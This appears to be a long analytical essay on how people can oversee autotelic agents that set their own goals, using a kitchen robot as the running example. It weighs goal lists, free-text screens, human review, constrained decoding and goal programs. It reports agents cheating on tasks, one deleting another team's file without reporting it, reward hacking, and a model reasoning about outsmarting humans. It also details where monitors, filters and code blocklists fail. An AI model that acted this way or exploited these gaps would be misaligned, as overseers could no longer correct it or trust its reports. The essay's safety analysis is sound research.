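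The differences between models matter more here than the rates themselves, which depend on how many openings for cheating the scenarios offer. All the models faced the same scenarios, yet one cheated almost eighty times as often as another. A person who had read and approved every task could not have predicted this difference from the wording. People set the tasks in these tests, but an agent that chose its own harmless goal could also cheat to achieve it.

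In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent met its goal but caused a side effect. It had to free up space in a shared store of software files, and did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. It finished without reporting the deletion.

Ecoffet and colleagues give two hypothetical examples of such harms, with different causes. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might exploit a flaw in its reward function by puncturing its own bag, so that it could collect the same dirt again and again. The same robot might also break a vase, even without exploiting its reward function, because it had never met one in training and had not learned that vases are fragile. An overseer checking the goal "collect dirt" would see no sign of either problem.

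Circumstances can also change what an approved phrase refers to. A reader might approve "Heat the pan at the stove" while picturing a pan of soup in an empty kitchen, where the goal is harmless. But the robot will act on the same words in many other situations, such as when the pan is full of oil, when somebody has left a plastic spoon in it, or when a child is standing beside it with a hand on the rim.

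A designer could have people review each goal together with the circumstances, much as the text world Little-Zoo pairs each instruction with a starting scene. This quickly makes the number of cases a problem again. Ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether a child is near the stove, describe 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations. With 150 goals, that makes 153,600 cases, which would take about 427 hours to read at 10 seconds each.

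Rules also help here. A single rule, "Heat nothing while a child is near the stove," covers half of the 1,024 situations. But the robot must be able to tell whether a child is near the stove, and checking the grammar doesn't test how well the robot sees.

### Testing the agent on every goal

A supporter of small goal spaces can answer that people needn't rely on the wording. If there are only 150 goals, testers can watch the robot pursue every one of them before anyone takes it home. They couldn't do this with free text, because the next goal may be one nobody has seen.

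Colas and colleagues tested IMAGINE this way, measuring its success on each goal over 30 attempts. At the same rate, the kitchen robot would need 4,500 attempts. At two minutes each, these would take 150 hours, which a manufacturer could easily manage. Testing every two-step goal would take 675,000 attempts and 22,500 hours, so the testers would need a simulator or many robots.

Thirty attempts are enough to find common faults but not rare ones. If a goal leads to harm at rate p, the chance of seeing no harm in 30 independent attempts is (1 − p)³⁰. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 9.5 per cent, so a goal that caused no harm in testing could still lead to harm nearly one time in ten. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 attempts per goal without harm, or roughly 15,000 hours for all 150 goals.

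Pooling the results from all 150 goals makes them look better than they are. With no harm in 4,500 attempts, testers could be confident that the average rate of harm was below about one in 1,500. But the average could be that low even if one goal was dangerous and the other 149 were safe, and the testers tested each goal separately to find any such goal.

Testers also have to notice the harm. Colas and colleagues measured the success rate for each goal, and by that measure a robot that cleared the counter by throwing away the dinner would have succeeded. They also counted certain interactions, such as bringing food to furniture, whether or not the agent was aiming for them. A kitchen tester could count broken plates and unattended flames in the same way, provided someone had listed them as things to count.

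Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both people and language models can be unreliable at detecting when an agent passes a task's checks while violating its intent. The benchmark therefore contains planted shortcuts, and a program can detect when an agent takes one. People testing a kitchen robot could similarly place a vase with a motion sensor in its path. Such traps make known kinds of harm easier to measure, but they can't reveal kinds that nobody thought to set a trap for.

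The choice of test kitchens matters as much as the number of attempts, because a robot that has heated the pan safely 3,000 times in its training kitchen may still fail the first time it finds a child beside the stove. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of models' training data. A robot's owner can't keep the goals private, because the robot practises them every day, but can reserve some kitchens for testing.

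Test results also go out of date, because an autotelic agent keeps learning after the test, and practice on one goal can change how it pursues another. The manufacturer could keep the results valid by stopping the learning when the robot leaves the factory, but that would defeat much of the purpose of building an agent that sets its own goals. Otherwise, the manufacturer would have to repeat the tests as the robot learns. A fixed list at least lets testers repeat exactly the same tests and see which goals the robot now pursues differently. They would also need to keep testing any goals they delete, since IMAGINE could reach goals it had never practised.

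## Screening free-text goals as they are proposed

If a robot writes its own goals, its owner can't read them all before it starts but can read each one as the robot writes it. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use this kind of readability to argue for the safety of what they call language agents, which combine a language model with files of ordinary sentences recording the agent's observations, beliefs, goals and plans. A surrounding program controls how the model uses the files, for instance by asking it for a plan that serves the stored goals. In a simulated town called Smallville, an agent named Sam Moore woke up one day with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day winning votes, which anyone who read its files that morning could have predicted.

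Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the design eases three problems. The first is a reward function that scores the wrong thing, as when an agent rewarded for the height of a red brick's underside flipped the brick over instead of stacking it. The second is an agent that learns the wrong goal because that goal coincided with the intended one in training. Agents trained to open chests with keys, for example, went on collecting keys they didn't need. The third is that people can't see why a neural network acts as it does. A language agent can be told to stack the bricks, and overseers can read its plan, perhaps using a program, and stop it if necessary.

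Only part of this applies to autotelic agents. LMA3, the text-kitchen agent, stores its goals as sentences, so it keeps the advantage that people can read them. But a reward function still determines which behaviour is kept, so the first two problems return.

### Objections to the readability argument

A stored sentence may not control what the agent does. For example, a program could save every task as its opposite and reverse it before acting. Overseers may inspect the program to work out what each sentence does, but this doesn't establish how the language model will treat the sentence.

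In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models managing a simulated share portfolio followed their written goal, which was either to maximize profit or to minimize emissions. Nearly all the models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps while messages urged them to abandon it. In another test, the researchers changed the written goal from profit to emissions after 15 steps. GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. Someone who read only the current goal would have been wrong about what those two were doing. An autotelic agent changes its goal constantly, so if it keeps a record of earlier attempts, it always has old goals to fall back into.

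A second objection is that the language model might have aims of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a future model that plans a Valentine's Day party in a way that secretly serves another end. They answer that the model isn't told its text drives an agent and doesn't learn while the agent runs, so it would have to keep any long-term scheme in the readable files. Both assumptions are weaker now that companies build models specifically to work as agents for long stretches and systems such as SIMA 2 train on their own attempts.

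A model's written reasoning may also be a poor guide to why it chose a goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini knew of experiments in which models left out what had influenced their answers, but couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4. More recently, however, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decrease in how well overseers can monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind also finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning is still legible.

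This weakens the argument but does not defeat it. If a separate policy or reward function takes the goal as an input, the model has to write the goal down, however it arrived at it. Overseers may still not learn why the model chose that goal. For example, "fetch the matches" reads the same whether the robot plans to light a candle or set fire to a curtain.

Inchul Yum worries instead that agents that are easier to direct are also easier to misuse. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini replies that many of the harms Yum lists would occur even without language agents, and that the list omits the catastrophe these agents are meant to prevent, which is people losing control of AI. This is a reasonable reply about overall risk, but readable goals don't protect against an owner who wants the agent to pursue harmful ones.

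### Why a list of forbidden sentences fails

Suppose the owner wants to stop the robot from heating a spray can. A grammar can express that goal in only one or a few sentences. A language model with ten ways to say "heat", eight to say "spray can" and five to say "on the stove" can write 10 × 8 × 5 = 400 sentences with the same meaning, even before it changes the word order. Such paraphrases can appear without any intent to hide a goal, as they did among LMA3's goals. Blocking single words instead would rule out useful goals, since a ban on "knife" would also block "move the knife out of the child's reach".

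Vague goals are harder still to screen, because their wording doesn't reveal the harm. "Get the kitchen ready for guests" could mean wiping the table or throwing away the medicines on the counter. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's log of mistakes by coding agents. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), and the agent tried to delete branches on a remote server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

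A clear goal can still lead to harm. In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite tweets to attract more engagement. The tweets became more toxic in about three quarters of GPT-4's runs, compared with 37 per cent when the model first listed possible risks and then chose among alternative versions based on safety. GPT-4 is an old model, but a reviewer today would probably still approve the goal "make this tweet more engaging".

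Like any blocklist, a list of forbidden sentences misses kinds of harm that nobody has thought of. Anthropic drops users' riskiest standing permissions when its automatic screening is on, but concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

A screen for free-text goals therefore has to judge meaning. The screen is usually a language model that receives the goal, a set of rules and sometimes a description of the situation, then accepts or rejects the goal. It can recognize a new paraphrase, and sometimes a new danger, but it will also make mistakes.

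### What an error rate means for thousands of goals

A screen can pass a forbidden goal (a miss) or stop an acceptable one (a false alarm). For illustration, take 9,000 goals, about as many as LMA3 collected in one run, and assume that 45 of them are forbidden. Assume too that the screen gets 9 per cent of each group wrong, the error rate that people found in LMA3's reward function. Then:

- it passes 0.09 × 45 ≈ 4 forbidden goals;
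- it stops 0.09 × 8,955 ≈ 806 acceptable ones.

The screen stops 847 goals, of which 41 are forbidden. Forbidden goals are so rare that even a fairly accurate screen produces about twenty false alarms for each one it catches. The screen reduces the share of forbidden goals from one in 200 among those proposed to about one in 2,000 among those that pass. Whether the four forbidden goals that pass are too many depends on what they are, since an owner might tolerate four wasted dinners but not four fires.

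These figures assume that the screen sees every goal, including those that relabelling adds.

People could instead read a random sample. If a sample of 300 goals contains no forbidden ones, they can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 1 per cent of all the goals are forbidden, because (1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. But 1 per cent of 9,000 goals is 90, twice the 45 forbidden goals in the example. With 45, a sample of 300 would contain none of them about 22 per cent of the time.

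Sampling works even less well after screening. If four forbidden goals remain among the 8,153 that passed, a random sample of 300 will miss all four about 86 per cent of the time. A reviewer would have to read about 4,300 goals, more than half of those that passed, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Sampling can show that a generator often proposes forbidden goals, but a small sample will probably miss the few that remain after screening.

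### How well real screens perform

The closest real case to the kitchen robot is *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind system that ran 53 robots in offices and kitchens over seven months. One model described the view from a robot's camera, a language model proposed tasks, and a language model was then prompted to reject unsuitable ones. The prompts for proposing and rejecting tasks both contained a "robot constitution", a set of rules against actions such as handling sharp objects or interacting with people.

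The researchers labelled 259 proposed tasks and found 31 that were unsafe or that the robot couldn't do. The filter passed 14 of these 31 and rejected 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks. All 14 misses were tasks for robots under a person's remote control, for which the prompt required more variety. The operators refused to carry them out.

A harder test used scenes containing people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. When a prompt asked for unsafe tasks, the filter caught 34 of 36 with the constitution and 4 of 36 without it. When the task generator also had the constitution, it proposed far fewer unsafe tasks, but the filter caught only 67 per cent of them. The unsafe tasks that a generator still proposes under a constitution may be the ones that a filter using similar rules is most likely to miss.

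Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *PlanGuard*, tested more recent models on 1,992 robot plans, half of them unsafe. Each model received a picture of the scene, the instruction and the plan. In one example, the robot turns on a burner and then puts napkins beside the stove. Their own small model, PlanGuard-2B, missed about one in eight unsafe plans and stopped about the same share of safe ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each classified about 80 per cent of the plans correctly, but GPT-5.5 missed more unsafe plans and Claude raised more false alarms. Llama Guard 4, a general filter for harmful text and images, missed about four fifths of the unsafe plans.

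In the published scores, PlanGuard-2B missed 31 of 250 unsafe plans when the kinds of hazard were absent from its training, compared with 30 of 250 when they were familiar. Its false alarms rose from 22 to 45 out of 250 on the unfamiliar kinds. So a screen that judges meaning can catch some harms that its designers never listed, but it also stops more good plans.

PlanGuard-2B did much worse on 100 plans that experts had selected because each step looked safe by itself. It caught 44 of the 50 dangerous plans but also stopped 27 of the 50 safe ones.

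Screens for software agents have been used more. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can send risky commands to a filter instead of asking the user. The filter makes a quick first decision, then reconsiders any command it stopped. The first step alone missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous commands and stopped 8.5 per cent of harmless ones. Adding the second step cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real commands, but raised misses to 17 per cent of 52 real dangerous commands. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent.

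In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A self-chosen goal has no user request behind it, so a household screen would avoid that mistake but would also lack the request as a useful guide. A version of the filter given only the agent's actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

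The filter never receives the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could mislead it. In tests, including them along with the results of earlier commands made the filter less accurate. This complicates the readability argument, since in this case the filter was more accurate with less of the agent's text.

An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested Claude Code's filter on deliberately ambiguous requests. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the system let through 81.0 per cent of the dangerous actions and stopped 19.8 per cent of the safe ones. One reason dangerous actions got through was that Claude Code allows edits to a project's files without consulting the filter. Anthropic has since strengthened the filter, but vague wording is not a problem only for this system. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) cites an audit against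 6,642 human-checked labels, which found that safety judges were substantially less reliable when ambiguous meaning and unfamiliar material occurred together.

The table applies the measured rates to the 9,000 goals in the example. The rates for the three models that judged robot plans are approximate because they come from published accuracy and F₁ scores.

| Screen | What it judged | Misses | False alarms | Forbidden goals passed, of 45 | Acceptable goals stopped, of 8,955 (rounded) |
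|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative screen | free-text goals | 9% | 9% | 4 | 800 |
| AutoRT's filter | robots' proposed tasks | 45% | 12% | 20 | 1,100 |
| PlanGuard-2B | robot plans | 13% | 13% | 6 | 1,200 |
| GPT-5.5 | robot plans | 32% | 9% | 14 | 800 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | robot plans | 14% | 27% | 6 | 2,400 |
| Claude Code's filter | real commands | 17% | 0.4% | 8 | 40 |
| Claude Code's filter | actions on ambiguous requests | 81% | 20% | 36 | 1,800 |

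Every measured screen missed more than the illustrative one. The error rates in the two rows for Claude Code's filter differ more than those of any two models in the table, so an owner can't choose a screen by its published error rate without knowing what kind of goals it was tested on. Most of these screens judged a detailed plan or a specific command, which gives a screen more information than a goal like "get the kitchen ready for guests" does.

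A screen that does well on single decisions may also change little in practice. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested screens on 324 human-labelled computer actions. The best one, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, recognized about 69 per cent of the unsafe actions. They then had it supervise an agent on 45 ordinary tasks with added hazards, such as clearing a browser's YouTube history without deleting anything else. The agent finished 37.8 per cent of the tasks unsafely without the screen and 33.3 per cent with it. Across the 580 scenarios in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), guardrails prevented only 19.9 per cent of agents' failures, though they raised false alarms in just 0.5 per cent of cases.

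### What human reviewers catch

One person would need 75 hours to read 9,000 goals at thirty seconds each, but only about seven hours to read the 847 that the illustrative screen stopped. Using the screen to choose which goals a person reviews therefore seems sensible, provided the reviewer still pays attention after hundreds of false alarms.

The largest recent test suggests that many human reviewers would approve a dangerous request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks and approved or refused the agent's commands. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the automatic filter blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers caught about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per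 cent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. But other evidence points to fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on reviewing what their agents did because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the action was approved automatically, a setting some users switch on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't include enough information about what the command would do.

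Fatigue could make a human reviewer worse than having no reviewer. Suppose the reviewer of the 847 stopped goals can release any that look harmless, and catches forbidden ones at the testers' rate of 13.6 per cent. About 35 of the 41 forbidden goals would then go back to the robot. Adding the four that the screen missed, 39 of the original 45 would get through. A reviewer who knew that the screen had stopped every goal on the list would probably do better, but the example shows why permission to overrule a screen should be given carefully.

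*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. Even an alert reviewer can therefore lack that information.

People seem to take more care over larger decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of requests to run single commands but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. A self-chosen goal is more like a plan than a command, so people might review a few goals a day quite carefully. But the 39 per cent includes plans that users rejected for any reason, so it doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they would have caught.

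## Designs that combine a fixed form with a language model

A designer can also let a language model come up with goals but fix the form in which it states them. There are five main ways to do this. For example, the owner of the kitchen robot with 150 single-step goals of the form "VERB the OBJECT at the PLACE" might want it to practise serving hot soup. The table shows how the robot would state that goal under each design.

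| Design | The goal as the robot states it |
|---|---|
| Choosing from an approved list | item 11, "heat the soup at the stove", and later item 114, "leave the soup at the table" |
| Writing under a mask | heat the soup at the stove then leave the soup at the table |
| A small goal language | `(once (and (hot soup) (on soup table)))` |
| General code | `def reward(log): return any(s.temp["soup"] > 60 and s.place["soup"] == "table" for s in log)` |
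| A vocabulary that grows with approval | serve the soup at the table (after a person has approved "serve") |

Both programs can require that the soup still be hot when it reaches the table, but the list and the mask can't, because the robot's basic vocabulary has no way to express this.

### Choosing from an approved list

In the simplest design, people approve a list of goals and the language model only picks from it or ranks it. The model can answer with an item number, and the robot ignores any answer that isn't on the list. ELLM's yes-or-no questions worked much like this. Gaven and colleagues' agent is also close to this design. It picks goals from a large set by predicting where practice will help most, although their method allows the set to change over time.

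People can read every goal before the run, but the model still decides when the robot pursues each one. If nobody resets the kitchen between goals, the model could choose "leave the towel at the stove" on Monday evening and "heat the pan at the stove" on Tuesday morning, with the towel still there. To prevent this, a program could track where things are and hide any goal that would complete a forbidden sequence, so the model couldn't choose to heat the pan while the towel was at the stove.

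When an agent's goals come from a list, its owner loses every goal that the list's writers did not foresee. This limits open-ended agents, which Carta and colleagues argue need to learn goals of increasing complexity, abstraction and variety over their lifetime.

### Writing under a mask

Constrained decoding lets the model write its own goals but blocks any word that would break the grammar. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token i a score zᵢ, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

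pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

As *XGrammar-2* (2026) explains, constrained decoding changes the scores before the model picks a token:

1. A program works out which tokens could come next in a sentence that the grammar allows.
2. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which makes that token's probability zero.
3. Softmax divides the whole probability among the remaining tokens, and the model picks one of them.

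For the kitchen robot, the mask at first allows only "heat", "wipe" and "leave". After "heat the", it allows the ten objects. If the designer has deleted only the goal "heat the spray can at the stove", the mask still allows "spray can" after "heat the" and blocks only "stove" at the end. A model that would have produced "stove" must then produce another location, so the robot might get the goal "heat the spray can at the counter". The designer would do better to delete every goal that involves heating the spray can.

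Even then, the mask changes which goals the model tends to choose. Suppose the model gives "heat" a probability of 60 per cent, "wipe" 30 per cent and "open" 10 per cent. After "heat the", it gives "spray can" 90 per cent and "soup" 10 per cent. The mask removes "open", which isn't in the vocabulary, so "heat" rises to 67 per cent. It also removes "spray can" after "heat the", but allows every object the model might name after "wipe". The robot therefore heats the soup 67 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent without the mask.

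Without the mask, the model would have written "heat the soup" 6 per cent of the time and a permitted wiping goal 30 per cent of the time. Heating the soup therefore accounts for only 6 in 36, or 17 per cent, of the permitted goals it would have written. *GrammarRL* (2026) explains that the mask checks only whether a sentence can still be completed, not how likely the model is to write the valid endings. Computing the correct probabilities is generally impractical, so the paper instead trains the model with the mask on and rewards whole sentences.

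A mask can also force the model to give the robot a goal when it would otherwise have answered "nothing needs doing", if the grammar has no such option. Designers can fix this by adding "do nothing" to the grammar. Strong constraints can also suppress the deliberation that leads to correct answers, according to the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026). A designer could let the model reason freely first and apply the mask only to the goal.

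If the grammar lets the robot join steps with "then", the model may also reach its length limit before it finishes a goal. The mask allows every word of "heat the soup at the stove then leave the", but a robot that carried out only the finished part would heat the soup and stop there. In *Stay Within Your Bounds*, Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) estimate in advance how far each partial sentence is from a complete one and steer the model towards an ending. In their tests, which included database queries and a formal language for rules about the order of events, every output was a complete, valid sentence.

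Speed is no longer a serious objection to grammar-constrained decoding. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) write in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* that existing methods needed tens of minutes to prepare a common grammar, because tokens don't line up neatly with a grammar's words. Their method does this preparation about 18 times faster. With the method in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), a model writes almost as fast under a mask as without one.

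The main benefit for overseers is that anything a program has proved about the grammar also holds for every goal the model writes. But *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) stresses that such guarantees cover only what the model can output and don't change what it prefers. If the same model also plans a robot's movements, the grammar for its goals does not restrict those plans.

### Goals as programs in a small language

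A purpose-built programming language can express conditions about time, order and scoring that a sentence template can't. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) developed one in *Goals as reward-producing programs* to describe games that people had invented.

Participants were placed in a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture, and each was asked to make up a single-player game with a scoring system. This produced 98 usable games. One involved bouncing a ball off a wall and catching it, and another involved stacking blocks in a set order. A third required the player to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. The participants weren't told to be realistic, but their games mostly involved throwing balls and stacking blocks, and none involved stacking balls.

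The researchers then translated each game by hand into their language, which they based on a standard language for planning problems. Every program has a section on what the player should do and a section on how to score it. It can also say how to set up the room and when the game ends. The basic units are predicates, which are tests such as whether the player is holding an object or whether one object is on another. Words such as "once" and "hold" place these tests in time. The most common structure, with a ball filled in, is

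`(hold (and (not (agent_holds ball)) (in_motion ball)))`

This describes a period when the ball is moving and the player isn't holding it, such as after a throw. The games contained 126 different structures of this kind. The five most common made up almost half of all uses, while 63 appeared only once, so people reused familiar parts but also invented new ones.

A program called an interpreter computes the score from the record of a player's actions, so the goal that people read is also the reward function. In IMAGINE and LMA3, by contrast, people can read the goal as a sentence, but a separate neural network or language model determines what counts as success. The interpreter still depends on its predicates. Davidson and colleagues left out a few rare ones and tried to ensure that any errors would miss real achievements rather than credit false ones. In a simulation, a program can look up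 whether a ball is in a bin, but a real robot would have to judge from its sensors whether soup was hot.

#### How the program invented new games

Davidson and colleagues' generator doesn't use a language model. It learned what a good game looks like from the 98 human games and then searched for more:

1. The researchers made 1,024 damaged versions of each game by deleting a random part and regrowing it at random from the grammar.
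2. They described each game g by a list of 89 features, φ(g), such as its size, whether any conditions were redundant and whether players had been seen to satisfy similar conditions. The score of a game is f(g) = θ · φ(g), where θ is a list of weights. Training chose weights that put the real games above the damaged ones.
3. An evolutionary search filled an archive of 2,000 cells, each reserved for a different kind of game. The search repeatedly altered a game or combined it with another, and kept the result if its cell was empty or held a lower-scoring game.

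The search started from random sentences of the grammar rather than from the human games. Drawing random sentences without the search filled few cells and produced low scores. The grammar made each game well formed, but the games were sensible mostly because of what the generator had learned from people.

After GPT-4 turned all the programs into ordinary English, a hundred people rated three groups of 30 games: human games, generated games of the same kinds, and generated games of kinds no participant had invented. Ratings of the human games and the generated games of the same kinds did not differ significantly on any of seven qualities, including fun, creativity and how human-like the game seemed. The raters found the generated games of new kinds less fun, less human-like and harder to understand than the human games.

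The raters often disagreed with one another, which makes a small difference harder to detect. The researchers had also dropped the ten lowest-scoring games of new kinds, so a typical game of a new kind may be worse than those the raters saw. The human games cover only 47 of the 2,000 cells, so the evidence that generated goals match human ones applies to a small part of the archive. Higher-scoring games also tended to get lower ratings for creativity, so a generator that learns to imitate human goals may be easier to trust but less inventive.

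Some of the generated games show why overseers should read the scoring rules. In one, the player was supposed to land golf balls in a bin but lost four points for each ball that stopped there. Another gave a point for every ball thrown, wherever it landed, so an agent could score by throwing balls at random. A person can spot both problems in the program before any agent trains on it.

The goal language can't easily express vague or subjective goals, such as "I want to do well in school", an example Davidson and colleagues give. They didn't train an agent on the games, so they don't show that richer goals make agents more capable. They suggest that language models could take over the translation and help the parts of a game fit together. A mask for the goal language could restrict a model to writing valid programs.

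### Goals as general code

A language model can also write goals in a general programming language such as Python, which removes most limits on what a goal can describe. Researchers have used code both to score an agent's behaviour and to set problems for it.

In *Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Pourcel, Carta and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes each goal as the code of a reward function, which scores the agent's attempts. Estimates of how difficult and learnable the goal is guide the model, and a single agent trains on these goals. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a model also writes the code for the training environment. When an agent failed to get through an obstacle course, for example, the system produced one with fewer obstacles. In preliminary experiments, a larger share of goals was learnable with the 2024 Pourcel and Carta method than with an adapted version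 of *OMNI-EPIC*. This should save training time, but it doesn't show that the agent ends up more capable.

#### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used code to set problems. One language model both writes the tasks and solves them. Each task consists of a program p, an input i and the output o that the program returns, and the solver has to work out the missing part:

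- in deduction, it sees the program and the input, and predicts the output;
- in abduction, it sees the program and the output, and finds an input that would produce it;
- in induction, it sees some inputs and outputs with a short message, and writes a program that also works on hidden examples.

Python checks the answers, so no language model has to judge them. The model also earns a reward for writing tasks of a useful difficulty. If the solver succeeds in a share r of its attempts at a task, the reward is 1 − r, but tasks that it always or never solves earn 0. A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.875.

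The training began with a single program that returns its input. A seven-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. This was 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model of its kind, although the earlier models had trained on problems chosen by people. The model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though it practiced only on code.

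Learning to write better tasks accounted for only a small part of the benefit. In a separate test, the full method raised the score of a general-purpose model of the same size from 39.8 to 46.8, and the model reached 45.4 when the researchers trained it only to solve tasks. Larger models gained more. Three sizes of the code model, from smallest to largest, improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, though all of these models are small by current standards.

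#### What the code checks catch

For deduction and abduction, Zhao and colleagues accept a new program only if it runs without an error, avoids certain Python modules and gives the same output twice. The published blocklist of modules has 15 entries but leaves out `shutil`, which can delete whole folders, even though the paper names it as an example of a restricted module. Python's built-in `open` function, which can overwrite files, doesn't need a module. Zhao and colleagues recommend running the code on a separate service, which limits the damage from harmful code that the list doesn't block.

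The repeated run is also a weak test. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes a possible trick: a puzzle that accepts an answer at random one time in fifty. The puzzle would look very difficult, but no skill would help to solve it. Two runs would agree about 96 per cent of the time, because 0.98² + 0.02² ≈ 0.96. Absolute Zero's ban on Python's `random` module would stop the obvious version, but its list of banned modules doesn't include `secrets`, which also produces random numbers.

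The ACES researchers saw a related problem, though not this one. ACES asks a language model for programming puzzles that need a particular combination of skills from a list of 20. In early experiments, the model sometimes wrote a simple puzzle and listed the requested skills in its description, even though solving the puzzle didn't require them. A second model relied on the description and labelled the puzzle wrongly. The researchers reduced the problem by having a model describe each finished puzzle without telling it which skills had been requested.

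ACES still produced hard puzzles. Across 11 models, the average success rate was 19 per cent on its puzzles and 60 per cent on an existing test. The researchers warn that a scaled-up search of this kind could discover harmful programs, such as tools for cyberattacks. They add that such a search needs a lot of feedback, which would either limit misuse or make it easier to detect.

Zhao and colleagues also report that a version of Absolute Zero based on Llama-3.1-8B occasionally produced disturbing reasoning. In one case, it wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need oversight. A few odd passages from a small model are weak evidence of a dangerous aim, but they appeared in the model's reasoning, where no check on the task programs could have caught them.

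An overseer can establish very little about general code without running it, because no program can predict what every possible program will do. The task format still helps, since Absolute Zero's solver can earn a reward only for a correct prediction, input or program, whatever the task is about. By contrast, a reward function written in code can reward a robot for anything its sensors record.

### A vocabulary that grows with approval

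The robot could start with a small vocabulary and ask for a new word when it needs one. A person would approve or refuse the request, and the mask would admit the word only after approval. Davidson and colleagues' goal language grew in a similar way, although the researchers made the changes themselves. They translated games into the language and extended it when a game contained something it couldn't express.

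The person has to approve a definition as well as a word. Suppose the robot asks for the word "serve" and defines it as "the soup is hot and on the table". A robot that pours hot soup over the tablecloth would meet that definition. The two programs in the first table have the same flaw. A reviewer who noticed it could require that the soup be in a bowl. The definition might itself be code, but the reviewer would read it only once per word, whereas with goals written as general code, someone would have to read a new program for every goal.

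Some words also deserve far more attention than others. With three verbs, ten objects and five places, one new word has the following effect:

| New word | Single-step goals it adds | Reading time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| an object, such as "battery" | 15 | 2.5 minutes |
| a place, such as "balcony" | 30 | 5 minutes |
| a verb, such as "serve" | 50 | about 8 minutes |

A connecting word adds many more goals. Approving "then" adds 22,500 two-step goals and every longer chain. An approval screen should therefore show the new goals that a word makes possible, and a program should repeat its checks on the enlarged grammar before the robot uses it. General verbs such as "use" and "prepare" need extra care because their meaning depends heavily on the object.

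Masking software usually assumes a fixed grammar. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) studies the harder case in which new rules arrive while the model is writing. A household robot can avoid this case by adding approved words only between goals.

This design slows the robot's learning, since it can't practise serving soup until somebody has answered its request. If it asks too often, its owner may start approving words without thinking, as the testers of coding agents did with commands. But reviewing a few new words a week would be much less work than reviewing hundreds of goals a day. Sigaud and colleagues point out that autotelic agents generally learn without any social interaction. Requests for words would give people a regular chance to teach the robot what they want.

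### When a fixed form leaves the content open

The five designs differ in what they leave for the language model to decide.

| Design | Fixed | Free | What people or programs can check first | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list | every goal | which goal the robot pursues, and when | every goal | goals that nobody wrote down |
| Mask | words and grammar | how the model combines the words | whether the grammar allows a forbidden pattern | goals outside the vocabulary |
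| Small goal language | predicates, time words and kinds of scoring rule | conditions and scores | the meaning of each predicate, and each program's scoring | vague and subjective goals |
| General code | the programming language and any task format | almost any condition a program can test | whether the code runs and avoids listed modules | most assurance about future goals |
| Growing vocabulary | the words approved so far | which words the robot requests | each definition and the goals it adds | time, and goals that need a refused word |

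Suppose the owner never wants the robot to heat a spray can. The owner can strike every such goal from an approved list, or the designer can use a mask to remove them all from the grammar. The small goal language may still allow it, because a hot spray can on the stove satisfies a general condition like `(once (and (hot any_object) (on any_object stove)))`. Davidson and colleagues' participants often used such general categories in their games. In a growing vocabulary, the owner might approve "can" with tinned tomatoes in mind and unintentionally allow spray cans too.

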